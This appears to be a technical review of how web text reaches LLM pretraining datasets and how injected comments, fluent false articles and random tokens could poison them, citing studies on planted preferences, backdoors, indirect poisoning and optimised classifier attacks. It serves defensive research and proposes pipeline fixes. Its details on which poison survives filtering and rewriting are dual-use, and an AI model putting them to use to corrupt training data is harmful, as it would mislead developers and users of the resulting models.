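Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots against one another, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left a total of 4 trillion tokens. Training runs on these tokens were disappointing. In one snapshot from 2013, the remaining text was worse than what had been removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better training results.

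A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and turn up in many snapshots. Deduplicating across snapshots removes them from the older ones but keeps low-quality pages that appeared only once. Penedo and colleagues suspect that deduplication helps mostly by removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm.

One drawback of FineWeb's method is that a page of garbage that stays online for a decade can enter the dataset once per snapshot, up to 96 times. Good pages that stay online are repeated in the same way, so the ratio of garbage to those pages doesn't rise. But the long-lived garbage has far more weight in the dataset than garbage that a site owner deletes after a month.

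Splitting the work among many machines has a similar effect. DCLM's developers divided their data into 100 parts and deduplicated each part separately, so a page could survive once in each. They later tested MinHash on the whole finished dataset and found that it would remove 85% of the 3.2 billion documents. Because their models had done well anyway, they questioned whether a moderate number of duplicates does any harm. Dolma 3's pipeline removes exact copies across the entire dataset but looks for near-copies only within each of 32 separate parts.

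### What quality classifiers reward

DCLM's quality filter is a fastText model, a simple classifier that scores a page by its words and pairs of adjacent words. Li and colleagues trained it on 400,000 examples. Half were ordinary web pages, used as the bad examples. The good ones came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter roughly measures how much a page sounds like a helpful answer, and it keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

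Dolma 3's classifier uses the same good examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations. Dolma 3's developers sort web pages into 24 topics, divide each topic into 20 tiers by score, and draw more heavily on the upper tiers. In one example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web pages left after deduplication, 3.15 billion contributed to the final training mix.

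Developers choose these classifiers by training small models on the filtered text and testing those models. DCLM's main test averages scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is perfect. In one comparison, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 27.5, and one trained on text selected by the fastText filter scored 30.2. Selecting pages by asking a larger language model whether each was suitable gave a score of 28.6 and took much more computation.

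Human judgment was a poor guide to which filters produce better models. Sixteen AI students and professors judged about 500 pages for DCLM, and pairs of them agreed 71% of the time on average. The filter based on prompting a language model matched their judgments best, but several fastText filters that matched them less well produced better models. A "quality" filter selects text that raises test scores, which is often not the text a careful reader would call good.

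### Four kinds of garbage

Suppose somebody publishes a million pages of each of four kinds of garbage on new sites that no blocklist includes. None of these papers ran that experiment, so the following table is a prediction based on their published rules.

| Step | Identical pages | Templated near-copies | Random tokens | Fluent false articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Pass, if the text is normal | Mostly pass | Mostly fail | Pass |
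| Language filter | Pass | Pass | Mostly fail | Pass |
| Exact deduplication | All but one removed | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Near-copy removal | Nothing left to do | Most removed | Pass | Pass |
| Quality classifier | Depends on the text | Depends on the text | Very likely fail | Often score well |

**Identical pages** are the easiest to remove. Deduplication would reduce a million copies in every snapshot to one per snapshot in FineWeb, or 96 in total, and to a single copy in Dolma 3. At 600 tokens per page, the 96 copies would make up about four billionths of FineWeb's tokens.

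Deduplication is more likely to remove **templated near-copies** when more of the page is template. For example, a 500-word page about plumbers might mention a town's name ten times and be otherwise identical for every town. Each change of name alters five of the page's five-word runs, so two such pages share 446 of their 546 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.82. MinHash would match that pair about 95% of the time, and would remove nearly all of a million such pages.

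Pages with more variable content can get through. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues found that MinHash had missed clusters of tax tables for different places, state-by-state salary calculators and colour-code reference sheets, some with hundreds of thousands of documents. These came from ordinary websites, not attackers. CuraWeb therefore adds a second pass that turns each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looks for pages with nearly the same list. Each match adds points to a page's score, up to 8 for the closest, and the pass removes the page when its score exceeds 10, so a single match isn't enough.

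The pass removed another 19% of documents. Even among the closest matches, 28% of the pages it flagged were not really redundant. The evidence on whether such a step helps is mixed, since it improved CuraWeb's models but an earlier version made DCLM's slightly worse.

**Random tokens** should mostly fail the filters that run before deduplication. Text drawn at random from a model's vocabulary mixes word fragments, punctuation and several alphabets. It tends to have too many symbols and too few common words, and the language filter is unlikely to give it a 65% probability of being English. Some pipelines also check for real words. *From Data to Device* (2026), about a mainly German model, describes a filter that requires a minimum share of valid words.

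Deduplication doesn't remove random text, because two pages of it have almost no runs in common. It makes the problem slightly worse by removing other documents. Dolma 3's deduplication removed 75% of documents, so any unique garbage that had survived until then would have made up about four times as large a share afterwards.

**Fluent false articles** pass both deduplication and quality filtering. A million articles that each describe a different invented battle in good English are not copies or near-copies, and they look like the explanatory text that quality classifiers score highly. Dolma 3's pipeline might even use the best-written ones several times.

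### Why nothing checks for truth

Changing "clockwise" to "anticlockwise" throughout the retired mechanic's article on bicycle brakes makes the instructions wrong but barely changes the page's length, punctuation, language or vocabulary. The rules and the fastText classifiers use such surface features, so both versions would get nearly the same scores.

More sophisticated classifiers don't fix this. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. The large model was told to award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and thorough reasoning, but its instructions don't mention accuracy. CuraWeb's classifier gives each page nine scores, including ones for knowledge and logic, but the filter that removes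 a third of its documents uses only the scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Its developers report that pages fail mainly because of garbled text or broken sentences, not factual errors.

*CORTEX (2026)* is a partial exception because it includes factual accuracy among the qualities it scores. According to its comparison of pipelines, none of C4, DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC does so fully. If a language model judges accuracy from the page alone, it can check the page only against what it learned in training. It might detect a false date for the French Revolution, but probably not an invented result in a village election.

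Checking claims properly would mean looking them up for billions of pages. Even the small FineWeb-Edu classifier took 6,000 hours of processing time on high-end AI chips to score the dataset. Removing every page that contains a false statement would also discard many novels, old news stories, jokes and arguments, which a model needs to learn from too.

Developers could instead trust some sites more than others. DCLM tested this with PageRank, a measure of how well linked a site is from the rest of the web. Keeping only the top fifth of pages by PageRank gave a test score of 26.1, compared with 27.5 for no quality filter. A reputation filter might still be useful against hostile text, but a developer who picks filters by test scores would reject this one.

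An early cutoff date is a cruder protection. DCLM's pool stops at the end of 2022, partly because its makers wanted to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. The cutoff also keeps out any poison published later, but it leaves a model trained on the pool without recent text. Most developers won't accept that for long. Dolma 3's web text runs to the end of 2024, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* used crawls up to October 2025.

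### Good text lost to strict filters

Making every filter stricter in response would throw away a lot of good text. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues found that the usual rules would have kept only 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents. The rule requiring a high proportion of letters, meant to catch garbled pages, was also discarding science pages full of formulas. They loosened three rules, dropped five and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage, which left 34.2 billion documents. Looser rules also let in more junk, which the next stage's classifier has to filter out.

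Filters in the other pipelines also remove useful text along with the junk. One rule that FineWeb took from C4, an older dataset, discards any page containing a curly bracket. This removes stray computer code from web pages, along with most pages that teach programming. Another C4 rule drops every line that doesn't end in punctuation. It improved test scores more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of tokens, which Penedo and colleagues decided was too much to lose, so they left it out. *DeGenTWeb* found that a similar rule in Dolma rejected many valid pages because of their footers.

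Quality classifiers also narrow the range of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has more on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel. Its three largest subject categories make up 48% of its documents, compared with 27% for CuraWeb's. Perhaps for this reason, the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses separate classifiers for general English, science and code, and none for mathematics.

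### Rewriting web text

A newer step changes the text instead of selecting it. A language model rewrites a web page more cleanly or turns it into questions and answers, and the developer trains on the result. *Olmo 3* uses this step heavily in midtraining, a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining run. One of its datasets contains mathematical web pages rewritten by another model, and a second contains multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions. About 58% of the 100 billion tokens in that stage are labeled "synthetic", although some of those come from sources other than the web.

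Developers do this because it improves models' performance. In a short trial, adding the rewritten mathematics pages raised a model's score on a test of school-level word problems by 27 points.

Rewriting should also destroy most crude garbage, since a model can do little with a page of random tokens except ignore it or make something up. False claims are more likely to survive. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of planted claims survived rewriting, while less natural kinds of poison did not. A rewriting model might correct an error it recognizes, but it could also turn a rambling false article into a clear and confident one.

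## Comments on web pages: how much injected text reaches a training set

Because the filters score whole pages, a comment on a respectable page should get through more easily than a page of spam. Graf and colleagues (July 2026) inserted simulated comments into crawled web pages, ran the pages through Dolma 3's pipeline, and counted how many comments remained. They posted nothing on real websites because that could have harmed the sites or their users.

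### The HalfLife estimate

Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

share of crawled pages that deliver poison = P(the page takes a comment) × P(the comment survives extraction) × P(it survives filtering)

| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Comment survives filtering | 5.5% | 134 |

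The result is about 0.13% of crawled pages.

The first figure comes from a sample of 181,857 Common Crawl pages, and it may be too high. A page's saved code shows that it has a comment section, but not whether a spam filter or moderator screens the comments, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge. Also, in a larger tally of 372,883 pages with comment software, only 23% had a form that people could use without an account. WordPress, the blogging software, ran on 85% of the pages in that tally.

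To check the second step, the researchers set up their own copies of WordPress with default settings and posted test comments on them. The comments appeared in the pages' code and in the plain text that Dolma 3's extractor produced.

The 5.5% is close to the rate for ordinary pages. It is the product of the pass rates for the rules, the language filter and the quality filter (28.8% × 40.4% × 47.1%). By the counts in *Olmo 3*, 15.4% of crawled pages pass the rules and the language filter, and about a third of the pages left after deduplication reach the training mix, which works out at 5%. Adding a comment seems to make almost no difference to a page's chances, so whether an injected comment reaches the training mix depends mostly on the article it is posted under.

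All of this describes one pipeline, and another might keep quite different pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same crawl and applied DCLM's filters to each result. They found that only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one extractor, and they recommend pooling the three results, which gives up to 71% more tokens. Pooling would also admit a page with a poisoned comment if it passed the filters under any one of the three extractors.

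Graf and colleagues also note that the big AI companies' own crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's, at different times, and may filter them differently.

### Why deduplication made no difference

Deduplication removed none of the comments in the simulation. Two of Dolma 3's three steps compare whole pages, and adding a comment to an article about brakes doesn't make the page a duplicate of another. The third step removes only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, and the test comments averaged about 220 bytes. A much lower threshold would catch repeated comments, but it would also delete quotations, song lyrics and legal phrases that legitimately appear on many pages.

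Deduplication could even keep the poisoned version of a page and remove the clean one. Suppose Common Crawl saved the mechanic's 500-word article in March and again in June, with a new 37-word comment at the end. The two versions share 496 of 533 distinct five-word runs, a similarity of 0.93, so the near-copy step would mark them as duplicates if it compared them. Dolma 3 would then keep the newer one, which has the comment.

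### Adverts never reach the text

Adverts seem to be a poor route into a training set, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. In 93% of the slots they found only an empty container that a script would have filled later, and nearly all the rest held fragments they couldn't classify.

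A crawler that runs scripts would capture more, so the study revisited 10,000 of the pages with an automated browser. Three quarters of the ad slots now held a frame served from another site, and browsers don't let the surrounding page read the contents of such a frame. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles and adverts that publishers insert themselves, which are ordinary text on the page but need the publisher's consent.

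The same accident has limited at least one real propaganda campaign. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, looked in Common Crawl for the websites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media. Common Crawl had indexed many of the pages, but their articles are loaded by scripts, and the copies DFRLab checked contained no article text. Paid press releases on the same sites were plain text, so Common Crawl captured them, and an open model from Meta could complete one almost word for word.

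### What survives rewriting

For the rewriting test, Graf and colleagues used four kinds of poison from an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They added each kind to between 257 and 310 documents that had passed the quality filter. Then they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
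|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in reply to a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| One company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but their trigger rarely did. The test used one rewriting model and one prompt, and a stricter prompt might remove more of the claims.

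### A planted preference in small models

The experiment with Citroen and Renault tested whether comments that get through have any effect. Graf and colleagues also planted preferences for Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 20 texts for each pair and used three poison rates, counted in tokens. A clean model preferred the company favoured by the poison a little over half the time.

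The table gives the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning is the later stage that trains a model to answer questions and follow requests.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
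| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The lowest poison rate, one token in 100,000, moved the largest model by 11 points. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift, and more of it in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest poison rate, and the two largest kept under 15%.

These texts were formatted as exchanges between a user and an assistant, which would look strange under a blog post and be easy to filter. A version without those labels, closer to a real comment, moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning. After tuning, that model favoured the planted company slightly less often than the clean model did. Even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so it's hard to say whether the effect would disappear in a big one or whether a different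 tuning recipe would preserve it.

For indiscriminate poisoning, the more important limit is that the experiment measured one planted preference at a time. The results show that a small amount of injected text can teach a model a preference, but not that it makes the model worse, since a model can come to prefer Citroen and remain just as good at arithmetic, French and everything else.

### From documents to tokens

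With comments of about 50 tokens on pages of 1,000 tokens, poison in 0.13% of documents comes to roughly 0.006% of tokens. (The 0.01% given earlier assumed shorter pages.)

That conversion probably understates the poisoned share of the training set. HalfLife's 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, and the pipeline discards most of those, including most of the clean ones. Ignoring deduplication, about 5,000 of every 100,000 crawled pages would reach the training set, 134 of them with a comment attached. Poisoned pages would then make up nearly 3% of the dataset's web documents. Web pages supply 76% of Dolma 3's training tokens, so the comments would make up about 0.1% of all its tokens. By this count, the comments could reach several hundred times as many documents as the full Wikipedia attack, compared with thirty times in the simpler comparison.

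But 0.1% is an upper bound, because it assumes a comment on every page that has a comment section. Dolma 3 started from 252.6 billion pages in 104 snapshots, or about 2.4 billion per snapshot, and the 3.4% with comment sections come to over 80 million pages. An attacker would have to post on all of them, and the comments would have to stay up until the crawler visited. An attacker who posted 800,000 comments, which is still an enormous spam campaign, would control about 0.001% of the tokens drawn from that snapshot. Nobody can add comments to a snapshot that has already been saved, so a developer who mixes old snapshots with new ones dilutes the poison further.

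The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publishes millions of pieces of propaganda, gives some idea of what a determined campaign achieves. DFRLab found that its English-language site had 37 pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That growth is rapid, but 40,000 is still tiny compared with 80 million, even though the operators control the site and don't have to get past moderators.

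### Too little text for general harm

Even the ceiling of 0.1% of training tokens is low for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. According to the Chinchilla formula, replacing that share with useless tokens would raise a Chinchilla-sized model's loss by about 0.00003 nats. To raise it by 0.01 nats, each poisoned token would have to do about 360 times as much harm as a useless one. In the campaign of 800,000 comments, each would have to do about 36,000 times as much.

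Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same poison rate directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poison meant to plant a backdoor. The poison did no visible general damage, as the poisoned models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within one point of the clean models' at every size. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models scored 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. The test doesn't cover the worst case, because Hu and colleagues wanted their models to behave normally until the trigger appeared, and benchmark averages can miss a small change in loss.

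The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Random characters might disrupt a model more per token than a fluent sentence does, but rewriting nearly always removes them, and a large block of them could get the host page rejected. A short, sensible-looking comment passes most reliably, but it isn't obvious how 50 tokens of that would harm a model in general.

An attacker has somewhat better odds in languages with less text online because, as Graf and colleagues point out, poison can more easily make up a large share of the available text. A campaign too small to matter in English might make up a noticeable share of the Icelandic web, and a developer who has little Icelandic text can't filter it as strictly without running short.

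### Removing comments before training

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline. The most direct is for the extractor to recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the article. Existing extractors can already do part of this. Resiliparse, whose extractor was used for Dolma 3, has an option to treat comment sections as main content, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation. Trafilatura, the extractor behind FineWeb, has a similar option and keeps comments by default.

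Finding comments reliably takes work. *No comments* (2021) describes a method for removing them from a varied collection of websites, in which a person inspects the code of each kind of site and records the markers around its comment section. WordPress's large share should reduce that work. So might a method that Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used in *AICC* to separate main content from clutter. They grouped pages that shared a template, ran a small language model on one page per group, and turned its decisions into rules for the rest. Only 0.4% of pages needed the model. Pages built from one template usually put their comments in the same place, so this method should work for finding comments too.

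However, developers may want to keep the comments. Ma and colleagues told their annotators to keep them because people wrote them. In many comment threads, somebody corrects the article or answers a question better than the author did, and on a forum, comments make up the whole page. Scoring comments separately would lose less text than deleting them all, but a filter that looks for poor writing won't reject a fluent false claim.

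Newer cleaning tools work line by line, which might help a little. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to delete individual lines or phrases. In one example, it cut an estate agent's invitation to email him from the end of a paragraph about house prices and kept the rest. Models trained on its output scored 3.8% to 4.7% better, in relative terms, than those trained on the best alternative, so developers have a reason to adopt it apart from security. But its training examples teach it to remove adverts, menus and spam, not to identify who wrote a sentence, so a well-written comment would probably stay.

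The second proposal is to give less weight to pages with open comment forms. This would penalise many good blogs whose owners may have forgotten to turn comments off. The third is to compare snapshots of the same page and flag any with new comments. This would catch a sudden campaign on old, quiet articles, where a burst of comments is unusual. It would also flag every active discussion, and it can't be applied to a page that the crawler has visited only once.

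Website owners could do more than any of these filters by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and removing repetitive comments. WordPress is again the obvious place to start, because in the larger tally it accounts for 79% of the forms that let strangers post. Changing its default settings would reach many sites whose owners have never heard of data poisoning.

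## Optimised poison against small classifiers

An attacker who controls 0.1% of the training tokens can do noticeable general damage only if each poisoned token does hundreds of times as much harm as a useless one. Researchers have studied how harmful a carefully chosen example can be, mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. In these experiments a program computes the poison, usually with full knowledge of the victim model, so the results are close to a worst case.

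### One altered digit among a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a type of classifier that separates two groups of examples with a boundary as far from both as possible. They trained it on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show, adding a single poisoned image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

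The poisoned image started as a real 7 with the label "1". A program then altered its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's error, and the bottom of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1. The altered image did much more damage than the original 7 with the same wrong label.

With only 100 training images, each one had a lot of influence, and the results varied widely from run to run. The attacker also knew the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic.

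### A floor that more data can't lower

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learning method, however much data or computing power it uses. Suppose a share β of the examples comes from an adversary who knows everything about the learner. A method can guarantee an error rate below ε only if

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate below 10%, β must be less than 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

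A spam filter shows why. Imagine two possible worlds. In the first, invoices are spam and newsletters are legitimate, and in the second it's the other way round. The filter learns from 1,100 messages labelled "spam":

| Messages labelled "spam" | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious spam | 900, genuine | 900, genuine |
| Invoices | 100, genuine | 100, planted |
| Newsletters | 100, planted | 100, genuine |

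The adversary planted 100 of the 1,100 messages, or 9.1%, and the two piles look the same. If the adversary does the same to the legitimate mail, there is no way to tell from the data which world the filter is in. Any rule it learns will misclassify at least 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail in one of the two worlds. Collecting more messages in the same proportions doesn't help.

Random label errors are much less harmful than deliberate poisoning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the standard result that many learning methods can reach any accuracy when fewer than half the labels are randomly flipped, whereas an adversary's share of the data sets a minimum error. Random errors therefore waste data, as in the (1 − 2η)² formula, and a developer can compensate by collecting more.

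The bound is the damage an adversary can always do in the worst case, and some learning methods will do worse. Kearns and Li also show that, with enough data, a method that picks a rule with nearly the fewest training mistakes will keep its error below ε if β is less than ε/4. At 3% poison, the best possible guarantee is therefore between about 3% and 12% error. Practical classifiers have limited data and usually minimise something easier to compute than the number of mistakes, so their error can exceed even 12%.

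### Poison that gets past a clean-up

A developer might try to remove the poison before training by discarding examples that look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters. Their criteria included an example's distance from the average of its category, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how badly the model fitted it. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each category, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the number of clean ones.

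| Task | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or real email (Enron) | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| Good or bad film reviews (IMDB) | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Barely changed |

All the older attacks that were tested failed against the filters. The new ones worked because the program chose the poisoned examples together, so that each looked normal beside the others. Filters of this kind are better at catching unrelated accidental errors than a coordinated group of poisoned examples.

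Poisoning did little damage to the digit classifier because the two categories are so easy to separate. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters allow little damage on that task when the attacker controls only a few per cent of the data.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test examples. The classifiers were also very simple. The spam filter's only input was the number of times each word appeared in a message, so a poisoned "email" was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

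### Smaller losses in deep networks

Neural networks proved harder to damage. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu again added 3% poison, this time to sets of tens of thousands of images. Some of the older attacks had almost no effect, and one made a digit-reading network slightly more accurate. Another took 2,153 hours of computation to lower that network's accuracy by 0.09 points. Their own attack was more effective, but lowered it by only 1.11 points.

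The same researchers found a considerably stronger attack a year later (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost at 3% poison. Three of the models are neural networks, and the fourth, logistic regression, is a simple classifier without their layers.

| Model and images | Accuracy without poison | Wrong labels only | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
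|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | about 23 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, small photos | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, more varied photos | 66.65% | – | 4.42 | 13.22 |

The last two columns show that unoptimised poison had almost no effect on the networks, while the same amount of optimised poison had a large effect. We therefore shouldn't assume that any one attack is the worst possible.

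Some of the 2023 damage, however, depended on pixel values outside the range found in real images. When the researchers kept the values within that range, the digit-reading network lost 5.87 points instead of 9.55, and a filter cut the loss to 4.36.

The 2022 paper also found that two older attacks weakened as the training set grew, even with poison held at 3%. Backdoors seem to follow a different pattern. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew.

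### How much poison it takes to force a chosen result

Lu and colleagues also asked how much poison an attacker needs to make training end at a particular set of bad parameters. Each training example pushes the parameters in some direction, and training settles when these pushes cancel out. At bad parameters, the clean examples push the model back towards better ones, so the poison has to push equally hard the other way.

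With the usual training losses for classifiers, one example can push only so hard in the direction that matters. This sets a minimum amount of poison, below which no attack can reach the chosen parameters. For a choice between two categories, the minimum is roughly

τ = 3.6 × ⟨w, g⟩

Here τ is the amount of poison as a multiple of the clean data, w is the chosen set of parameters, and g is the gradient, which describes how the average loss on the clean data changes as the parameters move away from w. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If the total is negative, there is no minimum amount of poison. There is also no minimum for a model that predicts a quantity and minimises the squared error, because a single extreme example can have an unlimited effect.

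The researchers used damaged models as targets. Another program had made these models by changing the parameters directly, which lowered their accuracy by 20 to 71 points. Reproducing them through poisoned data would require 0.98 to 2.48 times as much poison as clean data. Poison would then make up 49% to 71% of the final training set, a larger share than any outsider will control in a web crawl.

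But an attacker who wants general damage doesn't need to reach a particular set of parameters. Reaching the ResNet-18 target, which had lost 21.69 points, required 1.29 times as much poison as clean data, but the network lost 13.73 points with only 3% poison. A little poison can therefore do serious harm, even though it falls below the threshold for complete control.

### Whether the worst case carries over to language models

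If a language model were as fragile as the Enron spam filter, comment spam could be a real threat. The filter's error rose by about ten percentage points with 1% poison. At the same ratio, poison at the 0.1% ceiling for comments would spoil one more prediction in a hundred. If each spoiled prediction added 4 nats of loss, average held-out loss would rise by 0.04 nats, which is a large increase. The more plausible campaign of 800,000 comments, making up about 0.001% of the tokens, would add only 0.0004 nats.

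There are good reasons to expect much less damage than this. An outsider who can't see the model or its training data can't compute the poison in the same way. If the dataset is open, an attacker could train a stand-in model on it, but that costs money and the stand-in may differ from the target. Graf and colleagues say it remains to be analysed how much the information open developers publish would help.

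Pretraining usually goes over most of its text only about once, but a single pass isn't much protection by itself, at least for a simple classifier. When Koh and colleagues tested a single pass on the Enron filter, their attacks still worked against every defence except the one that discards badly fitted examples, which reduced the damage a good deal. The neural networks in the studies by Lu, Kamath and Yu trained until they converged, so those results don't show whether a single pass would protect a deep network.

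A better reason for doubt is that a language model gives probabilities and can use context. The spam filter in the two-worlds example has to give one answer for invoices, whereas a language model can learn that a certain kind of page often contains nonsense and still predict other pages well. Suppose 3% of its training documents are poisoned and it learns the mixture perfectly. It will then give any clean document at least 97% of the probability it would have given without the poison. The extra loss for the whole document is at most −ln(0.97), or about 0.03 nats. For a 1,000-token document, that is about 0.00003 nats per token.

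No real model learns the mixture perfectly, and the poison harmed the classifiers largely because they couldn't fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. When Koh and colleagues restricted the spam classifier more tightly, leaving it less freedom to fit unusual examples, the poison generally did more damage unless a data filter caught it. Similarly, logistic regression lost more accuracy than the neural networks in the 2023 study. A large language model has far more room to learn the poison separately, so its loss should be nearer the 0.00003 than the 0.04, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

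However, the minimum amount of poison in the threshold formula falls as the number of possible answers grows, and a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens. By the general version of the formula, its minimum would be about 30 times lower than for a choice between two categories. But in the image experiments, Lu and colleagues found that the two-category version predicted what their attack could achieve much better, even when there were many categories.

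### Computed poison in pretraining

Computed poison can affect a language model during pretraining, at least for a narrow purpose. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to help dataset owners find out whether somebody had trained on their data. They computed passages to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without including the secret in the training data, a method they call indirect data poisoning.

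The researchers tested models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough for the secret to show up clearly in a statistical test. They computed the passages with one model and then trained the victim model from scratch with different starting parameters, so they didn't need to know the victim's exact parameters. They did need a trained model for the computation, and had to know the victim's architecture and how it divided text into tokens.

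The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on seven standard benchmarks. Bouaziz and colleagues intended this, since a dataset owner has no reason to make the model worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show what poison computed to cause general damage would do. They also inserted their passages, with repetitions, directly into text that had already been curated, so the experiment doesn't show whether such passages would survive deduplication and quality filtering.

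## Random noise in language model pretraining

Random tokens are the crudest poison an attacker could use, and researchers have measured their effect on pretraining better than that of any other kind. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same design and size as GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on text from OpenWebText, an open dataset of 8 billion tokens. They trained one model on clean text only and the others on datasets in which 1%, 5% or 20% of the tokens were random.

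To make the noise, the researchers drew tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. They drew roughly 100 of these more often than the rest, because certain tokens tend to be more common in real garbage on the web. They added the noise alongside the clean text instead of scattering it through real sentences.

Held-out loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. A model of this size typically has a loss of around 3 nats on such text, so the increases were roughly 0.006 and 0.03 nats. No run collapsed, and the loss kept falling throughout training.

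Part of the increase comes from training on less clean text. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the noisiest one spent a fifth of its training on noise. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained on equal amounts of clean text. Repetition also limited the harm. By the published settings, training covered about 200 billion tokens, or 25 passes over the dataset, so even the noisiest model went over the clean text about 20 times. A large model that uses most of its text only once would lose new text to the noise, rather than a repeat.

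### Why the model can keep noise and text apart

If a passage begins "gravel Tuesday ;; ribo 7th", the next token is very likely to be random too. The best prediction is then to spread the probability over the whole vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token if all tokens are equally common. A passage that begins "She put the kettle on" doesn't resemble noise, so the model can predict the next token as it would have without the poison.

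The noise also contains almost nothing to learn. A model can learn which tokens are more common, but an adjustment that helps with one random passage doesn't help with the next. The loss on the noise fell very slowly during training.

Ru and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let α be the noise share, p_c the typical probability the model gives to the right token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose the model could give up a little probability ε on clean text to gain ε/k on noise. The exchange rate k is very large, since making one random token more likely does nothing for the thousands of others. A small trade of this kind lowers the overall training loss only if

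α > k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n)

Below the threshold share of noise, the same model is best for both the mixture and clean text. The proof shows only that k is at least of the order of 1/p_n. If k were exactly 1/p_n, and p_c were 0.05 (a loss of 3 nats), the threshold would be 1/1.05, or about 95% noise. The experiment found some harm at 5% noise, so the result describes the best possible model more accurately than it describes a real one.

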